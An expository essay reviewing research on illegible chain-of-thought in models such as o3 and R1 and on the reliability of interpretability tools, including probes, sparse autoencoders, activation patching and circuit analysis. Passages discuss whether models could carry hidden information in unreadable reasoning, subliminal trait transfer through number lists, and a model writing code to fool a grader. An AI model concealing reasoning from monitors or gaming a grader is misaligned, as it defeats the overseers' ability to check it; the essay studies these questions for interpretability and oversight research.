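A Meta report, quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's essay, provides some direct evidence for this. It found that gibberish usually declined early in reinforcement learning but could increase later, after some attempts containing gibberish had succeeded. The finding doesn't show that the gibberish was useless, since training would reinforce useful gibberish too.

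The deletion test also has weaknesses. A model may do worse after a deletion only because it has never seen reasoning with a gap in it, just as image classifiers can fail on photographs with missing pixels. Meaningless text may also help by giving the model more passes before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. Replacing the strange passage with a string of dots of the same length is therefore a better test of its content than deleting it.

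On easy questions, deleting reasoning text may have no effect because the model doesn't need to write anything down. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found evidence that models do some of their reasoning without putting it into words, but less so on harder tasks.

A passage that doesn't help another model isn't necessarily empty. One model's number lists passed on its fondness for owls only to models with nearly the same starting weights.

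### Which parts of readable reasoning matter

Researchers have mostly tried these tests on reasoning that people can read. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from the reasoning, and performance hardly changed. It then replaced each number with a single special token, which worked better than the original text for multiplying five-digit numbers but worse on a task where the tokens had to store larger numbers. For these problems, the text seems to work mainly as storage and doesn't need to be good English.

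*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut reasoning traces short at various points and gave the partial traces to the same model or a different one. Accuracy rose as the models received more of the text, mainly because of its relevant content. But Quanta Magazine reports a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on answers to math questions.

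Neither people nor language models can reliably pick out the important reasoning steps by reading. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, defined a step's importance as the change in expected reward when the model's text includes it. If 12 of 20 continuations reach the right answer from just before a step and 18 of 20 from just after it, its estimated importance is 0.3. Language models that judged importance from the wording recovered this measure only partially. So whether a step reads clearly or strangely is not a reliable guide to whether it matters.

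### The same model on a different server

The results of one study of illegible reasoning depended heavily on who was running the model. In 2025 a researcher who writes as Jozdien had DeepSeek's R1, an open reasoning model, answer 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility. The average was 4.3, and about a fifth of the chains of reasoning scored 7 or higher. Of the 60 worst, 42 led to incorrect answers, so the other 18 came before answers that were at least partly right.

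*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, repeated the experiment on a different company's servers. The average score fell to 2.3, and no chain scored above 5. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 40.5%, and the share of incorrect answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%.

This is good evidence of a sampling problem, because the model was supposedly the same and the gibberish nearly disappeared. The cause is unknown. Both companies apparently stored the weights at the same reduced precision, and DeepSeek no longer offered an official version for comparison. But anyone who interpreted the original passages as R1's private language would mostly have been interpreting the effects of a faulty setup.

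Jozdien accepted the criticism but pointed out that illegible text might still help a model, even if readable text would help it more. nostalgebraist agreed that the new run hadn't tested this. A test would have to stop the reasoning where it becomes illegible and check whether the answers get worse. In an earlier test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jozdien had found very little overall relation between legibility and accuracy, although on many individual questions legible reasoning did better or worse than illegible reasoning.

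The scores need careful interpretation. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports difficulty reproducing the behavior in open models and describes limitations of using a language model as the judge. For example, the judge might give a bad score to Chinese words that make sense in context.

### Is o3 a special case?

A faulty server is a less likely explanation for o3's strange words, since OpenAI runs the model. The words are also too common to be rare glitches. According to a commenter on *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text.

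Bronson Schoen, who worked on the study that published many of the o3 examples, argues in the same discussion that words gradually took on new meanings during training on hard problems, while the long repetitions came mostly from the safety training that followed. If so, the repetitions, which are the most alien-looking part of the text, are probably just left over from training, and the part that might help the model reason looks much more like English.

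Another commenter replied that even o3's earlier reasoning was much harder to read than that of any other model family, including more capable models. If so, the unreadability would be an accident of one company's training rather than something strong reasoners tend toward. Schoen objected that other companies may have trained their models to write readable reasoning. This is possible, but companies rarely disclose such training, and the commenter complained that Schoen could use the same argument to dismiss any readable model as counterevidence.

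R1's developers came closest to a controlled test when they added a reward for sticking to one language. Performance got slightly worse, which suggests that mixing languages had been useful to the model. However, almost any extra reward might distract a model somewhat from getting the answers right.

Models seem confused when someone shows them the odd words in a prompt, and the two sides also disagree about what this means. The confusion would count against a private vocabulary, but Schoen considers the test invalid because the models handle prompts and their own reasoning as separate channels.

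### Learning from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues avoided the ambiguity of English by using mazes. They trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 examples, each with a 30-by-30 maze, a record of an A* search for a path, and a correct path. A* is a standard algorithm that always explores the cell with the lowest g + h next, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A cell four steps from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, scores 4 + 5 = 9. The record lists every cell the algorithm adds or finishes, so a program can check each line.

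They then made a second training set by swapping the records between mazes. Each maze still had its own correct path, but the record before the path described a search of a different maze.

| Mazes used in training | Search record used in training | Accuracy on new mazes of the same kind (%) | Accuracy on differently generated caves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching, without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
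| Branching, without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Branching, without loops | From another maze | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| With loops | From another maze | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped records did better than those trained on correct ones in every column, although none of their correct answers followed a valid search of the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

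So reasoning text can improve answers even if its content has nothing to do with the problem. This is evidence that the text is filler rather than a private code, because nothing in the swapped records would have trained the models to encode information about the current maze. The records might have helped by providing extra passes before the answer, or by teaching the models general facts about mazes, such as which cells are neighbors. Replacing the records with dots during training would help distinguish these explanations.

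Swapping only some of the records lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of swapped records approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

Reinforcement learning could make the models trained on correct records more accurate but less likely to produce a valid record with a correct answer. For the model trained on mazes with loops, accuracy on new mazes of that kind rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. One illegal step invalidates an entire record, so an invalid record could still have been mostly right and useful.

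A swapped record is also an orderly search, unlike o3's gibberish. A reader who didn't compare it with the maze would probably find it convincing.

### Garbled strings that several models can read

The opposite can happen too, with text that looks meaningless but isn't. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of ordinary sentences. They started with a sentence's words in random order, mixed in some exclamation marks, and replaced one token at a time. If S is the original sentence, the search looked for the string x that maximized

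the sum over models M and tasks t of log P_M(S | x, t),

where a task might be to translate the string into normal English. Part of one result, from a math problem about starfish, reads "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly. seastar collectedthe".

Duan and colleagues ran the search with two models, then tested the strings on five others. In one test, the models answered questions about invented things, so they couldn't rely on memory. They averaged 98% with the original sentences, 80% with the garbled ones and 54% with the shuffled starting strings. On 100 easy math problems, the averages were 88%, 54% and 27%. The shuffled strings serve as a control, and the lower scores on them show that the search added something beyond a jumble of the right words.

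Much of the effect still came from ordinary words. When Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time, those from the original sentence usually had the most influence on the model's final activations. As the models processed the question, their activations for the garbled text also became more like those for the original sentence. Strings built without any of the original words worked much less well.

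This looks more like reading through noise than reading an unfamiliar language, but that doesn't explain why the searched strings did better than the shuffled ones. Some of the added tokens may carry meaning that several models share. The garbled text also has some regularities that a model can learn, since fine-tuning on garbled math problems raised accuracy on new garbled problems to 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after fine-tuning on the normal versions.

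Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models to follow instructions by training them on garbled instructions paired with normal answers. On a broad benchmark, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after this training, the same as with readable instructions. But it scored 58.2% when the training instructions were left blank, so most of the training's benefit didn't depend on them. The gap was wider for Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with garbled instructions and 63.1% with blank ones.

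The strings came from a deliberate search for text that models could decode. They show that gibberish can carry information between models, but not that o3's gibberish does.

### Right answers and wrong reasons

In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, which made it harder to avoid the question of what such models are doing. Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the maze study, doesn't dispute the achievement. His group's paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to treating the text as a record of thought. He told Quanta Magazine that the text may work like mumbling to jog one's memory, helping the model retrieve and combine patterns from its training data. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model reasons as a human would, and he attributed some earlier critical results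 to a quirk in obsolete models.

They disagree partly because "the wrong reasons" can mean two things. The written steps may not describe the computation, as with the model that added 36 and 59 one way and described another, or the computation itself may be an unreliable patchwork that happens to give the right answer on familiar problems. The maze experiments are strong evidence that written steps can fail to describe the computation. They are weaker evidence that the computation is unreliable, because a model could carry out a sound search in its activations while writing irrelevant text. Kambhampati's retrieval hypothesis needs separate evidence, such as failures on problems that the same method should solve.

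Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what the model wrote while working it out. But the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argues that for people to trust models on problems where answers are harder to check, right answers also need to come from right reasons. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the chain of thought instead of the original, so outsiders can't see whether the original contained strange passages or test what effect any such passages had.

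## Controls, interventions and their limits

Researchers with full access to a model can run almost any test, but many tests can't distinguish artifacts from real findings. A test can do so only if its results tend to differ between the two. As an invented example, suppose a strange latent is equally likely to be real or an artifact, and it passes a test that 90% of real latents and 87% of artifacts pass. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the pass rates, 0.90/0.87, so the probability that the latent is real rises from 50% to about 51%. If it instead passes a test that 60% of real latents and 5% of artifacts pass, the probability rises to about 92%.

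The 60% test rejects four in ten real latents, so a latent that fails still has about a 30% chance of being real. These probabilities also depend on how many latents are real to begin with. If only one in ten is real, a latent that passes has a 57% chance of being real.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a finding is real if artifacts often pass it too. Researchers can estimate how often that happens by running their tool on cases where they know the finding can't be real, or where they already know the right answer.

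### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. This is probably because even a random network turns the same word into the same numbers every time, so the average still reflects which words a sentence contains. A probe can then learn to associate words like "awful" with negative reviews.

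The paper proposes comparing the trained network with B copies that have fresh random weights. If T measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies whose T is at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

The paper's experiments used 20 random copies. If a trained network beats all of them, p = 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random copy does as well, p rises to 0.095. Twenty copies are too few to test many layers with a correction for multiple comparisons, which the original salmon analysis lacked. For BERT's 12 layers, the simplest correction lowers the threshold to about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random copies to reach.

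Even without that correction, many probe results failed the test. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than chance, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The trained BERT may still represent sentiment, but the accuracy of these probes is not good evidence that it does.

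What the test measures also depends on which parts of the network are randomized. In another experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. For the baseline, they randomized its layers but kept its learned embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens at the input. The embeddings already contained some geographic information, which a fully random network would have lacked. Using a fully random network as the baseline could therefore have made the layers seem to compute information they had only passed along. Predictions from the trained model's final layers were still better than those from the baseline that kept the embeddings.

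#### What a random transformer preserves

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of those models. A language model described each latent from texts that activated it, then used only that description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the latent. In many settings, latents from random transformers scored about as well as latents from trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models.

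Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may be describing the random networks correctly. Most words are rare, so text is already sparse, and a random network can preserve that structure. Their control supports this. When they gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, the scores fell to near chance. If SAEs produced interpretable latents from any numbers, the scores should have stayed high.

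A latent for a single word in a random transformer is not a method artifact, because the network does respond to that word, even though it didn't learn to. The max-pooling speckle in untrained image classifiers was also a real property of the network. Comparison with a random network therefore separates what training produced from what was there before, but doesn't separate real patterns from artifacts.

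Some artifacts can also pass the comparison with a random network. For example, an SAE can split a circle of weekdays into seven separate latents, but only if the model has learned the circle, so this artifact would not appear in a random network. *Dead Salmons* itself calls beating random networks a very low bar.

A better measure can be more useful than a better baseline. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the latents there represented more abstract things. In random models, latents activated mostly on one or a few tokens at every depth.

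### Planted features and half-random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used synthetic activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each data point. They trained four SAE designs on this data, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, and checked how many of the original directions the latents matched.

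When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance.

An SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct the data fairly well partly because the feature frequencies were drawn unevenly. An SAE that learns only the most common 8% of features covers about 55% of all feature activations. The features it misses are the rare ones, which would include an unfamiliar concept that a model uses only occasionally.

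Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data, with correlated features, would only make the task harder. That isn't certain, because features interfere more in their 100-dimensional space than in Gemma 2 2B. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,304.

For real activations, they built baselines by preventing SAEs from learning some of their parts. In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder weights did, which largely fixed in advance what would activate each latent. A milder version let the decoder directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction was at least 0.8. On Gemma, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

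| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These are average scores, not pass rates, but the averages are so close that a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features. The editing result is the most surprising because it comes from an intervention. Researchers change the latents for "Paris" so that the model outputs Japan as the city's country, then check whether it still outputs French as the language spoken there.

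The best-performing baseline is only partly random, though. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can be a mixture of 0.8 parts random direction and 0.6 parts learned direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so both measures distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. But at predicting a concept from a single latent, fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE at that setting. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one of them will probably correlate with almost any concept.

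### Patches that work for the wrong reason

A probe can find information that the model never uses, but changing such information should not change the output. To test whether a language model uses the information, a researcher can run it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's activations with those from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", that component can affect which city it outputs.

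Concepts rarely fill a whole component, so researchers often patch a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, a is the activation from the source text and b is the activation in the current run, the patched activation is

b + (v·a − v·b)v.

Patching an activation along a direction v leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023) showed that such a patch can have exactly the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

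The smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. Only unit 3 carries the signal to the output, because unit 1 is not connected to it and unit 2 is always off.

An input of 1 puts the units at (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 puts them at (5, 0, 5). The difference is (4, 0, 4), and its part along the diagonal between units 1 and 2 is (2, 2, 0). Patching in that part moves the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch does this by using the variation in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, which is never on in normal operation, but a researcher would mistakenly conclude that the diagonal stores the input. Patching units 1 and 2 completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, even though patching only the diagonal changes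 it.

Makelov and colleagues found the same oddity in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with the name that appears only once. An earlier study had shown that the model tracks which of the two names came first. An automated search for a direction with that information found one in a feed-forward layer that the earlier study had judged unimportant. The researchers measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where anything over 100% means that it now favored the wrong one on average:

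| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8 |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7 |
| The same direction, without the part that can't reach the output | 13.5 |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7 |
| The same direction, after a similar removal | 127.5 |

The direction in the residual stream (the running total that all the layers read from and add to) kept most of its effect, while the direction in the feed-forward layer lost most of its effect. Feed-forward layers have many dimensions in which the illusion can arise. This one compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect downstream.

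#### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as reflecting how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the check is faulty. Unit 3 is the obviously correct answer in the three-unit network, but the patch keeps only 20% of its effect when the part of unit 3's direction that can't affect the output is removed.

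That figure depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the direction after removing part of it, which shortens it. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the patch has its full effect, but so does a patch along the misleading diagonal. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct direction does. Either way, the check fails to single out the misleading direction in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. It fails because the network has only one output, so every direction reduces to the same one after the removal. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has 768 outputs, so the check may well be more informative there.

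Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 effect too weak to count, because the patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a job, so one that supplies half of the shift matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The effect is real, but the model's preference started out strong. The model normally favors the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the log-odds would bring that down to roughly 6 to 1.

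Both teams found the name information in the residual stream after the same layer, and hardly any in the feed-forward activations. They disagree about whether a direction belongs to the model's mechanism if a patch can use it but ordinary inputs don't. Patching such a direction works for controlling the output, but someone who wants to know how the model normally picks a name should also check that the patched activations resemble ones that occur without a patch. In GPT-2 they did not, since the patch made the layer contribute strongly in a direction where it usually contributed little.

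#### Effects that other parts cover up

Interventions can miss a real mechanism too. Suppose component A adds 3 points to the right answer's score while component B adds nothing. When a researcher switches A off, B becomes active and adds 2.5 points, so the score falls by only half a point. A looks unimportant even though it normally adds the full 3 points. Researchers have found such backup behavior in large language models, and *Dead Salmons* calls it the "hydra effect". Switching off A and B together would reveal it, but only if the researcher already suspects B.

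Information can also be spread so widely that no single part seems to contain it. Wu and colleagues looked for the name information in the attention heads of the layer where it emerged. Patching any one head never changed the answer in the right way, but patching the combined output of all the heads did so in about 48% of cases.

### When methods agree

If one test can mislead in either direction, using several can help, but how much their agreement adds depends on whether they can fail together. Suppose a finding is equally likely to be real or an artifact, and each of two tests passes 80% of real findings and 20% of artifacts. If the tests err independently, a finding that passes both has a 94% probability of being real (odds of 16 to 1). If they share a flaw that makes them always give the same result, the second test adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%.

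Two crosscoders with the same sparsity penalty would probably both mark old concepts as new, and two attribution methods that average over noisy copies will erase the same fine detail. Several superhuman Go programs made the same blunder. In each case, the methods or models agree because of something they have in common.

In their work on names in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues derived one direction from the attention heads that later copy a name, by calculating which direction would shift those heads' attention most. They found another by a search that used only the model's outputs and assumed nothing about the heads. Patching either direction in the residual stream reversed the model's preference on average. But both methods assume that the information lies along a single direction, so their agreement can't support that assumption.

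Two dictionaries that disagree may both describe something real, as when they divide a color wheel at different points. AlphaZero's chess concepts also had to be teachable to another network, a test that didn't depend on the calculation that had found them.

### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass even perfect tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available measurements fit only one value of it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to try every possibility.

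One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, or by checking separately for "left on, right off" and "right on, left off". Both methods give the same outputs, but only the second has intermediate values that distinguish the two inputs.

Méloux and colleagues searched a network with two hidden layers of three units each for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do its whole task when the rest is removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways that fitted the activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Swapping values between inputs confirmed 159 such matches without error, including matches for both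 algorithms.

When each hidden layer was enlarged from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

Some of these explanations differ very little. Méloux and colleagues count two as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so two that differ by only one redundant unit may qualify. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise, and a language model can be tested on far more. But a larger model also has many more possible circuits, and nobody has shown that the extra tests are enough to rule out the extra circuits. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

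#### Maps that do the computing

Researchers who start from an algorithm need a map between its variables and the network's activations. In the task with names, the algorithm might first determine whether the repeated name came first or second. The map converts a layer's activations into new numbers, some of which represent that variable. The researcher swaps those numbers between two sentences, converts the result back into activations, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

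Usually the map is linear and can only rotate the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, some map will fit any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof makes a few further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
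- Every output can be reached from some state of each layer.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

If a layer still contains the entire input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variable itself and then produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer.

In practice, Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks as maps and reached 100% accuracy on the name task with randomly initialized language models. They also fitted the algorithm to two small trained models that can't do the task at all. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly throughout training and even before it began. A linear map was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose with the model's performance.

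The linear map is the more useful test because random networks fail it, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, but noted that small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. Linearity is therefore a reasonable assumption, but the test would miss any concept stored nonlinearly. Relaxing the restriction enough to catch every such concept would also allow explanations of networks that have learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose a point in between, and researchers never agreed on one in the older debate over how complex a probe may be.

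### One true mechanism or a useful model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has only one ur-explanation, an ideal account of its behavior in terms of the structure it has learned. On this view, the thousands of XOR explanations show that current tests are too lenient. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter test might require an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit would not be enough, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. It's also hard to see why a completely different algorithm should be ruled out because its circuit has one extra unit.

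*Dead Salmons* takes the pragmatic side and treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network. Researchers first decide which questions it must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. Different purposes call for different questions, but once someone has fixed all three choices, which explanation does best is an objective matter. Two XOR circuits may tie if the only questions are about outputs. If the questions include what happens when a particular hidden unit is switched off, one circuit may win. If a tie remains, the paper wants researchers to report it as uncertainty instead of publishing whichever explanation they found first.

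A similar situation has long existed in physics. As Méloux and colleagues point out, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

A pragmatist who only wants to control the output can accept the diagonal in the three-unit network, but a realist has to reject it because the network never uses that route. A claim about unfamiliar cognition is usually the realist claim that the model depends on a certain concept. A pragmatist would make the weaker claim that we can predict what the model will do by treating it as if it had the concept.

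#### Predicting what a change will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) put several interpretability tools to this pragmatic test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* An automated system looked for unexpected behavior in language models, such as a coding mistake, then edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behavior still occurred. In one case, a model seemed to make an error because a function's parameter names were misleading, so renaming the parameters should have prevented it.

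The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, including an SAE. None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model or any of the three predictor families. The tools' output usually included both the suspected cause and the behavior, but these were already visible in the transcript, and the output almost never identified one as leading to the other. A tool did help in the case of the parameter names, but tools misled the agents about as often in other cases.

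Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of these behaviors were simple. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal signs of what it is doing. Investigators also often use these tools to learn what a model believed rather than what would have changed its answer. Still, the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

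Training on thousands of such edits was more successful. It made two models considerably better at predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their own answers, although the training included no hints of that kind. A yes-or-no prediction can be accurate without describing any mechanism, so it could satisfy a pragmatist who only needs to anticipate the model's behavior, but it would not answer a realist's question.
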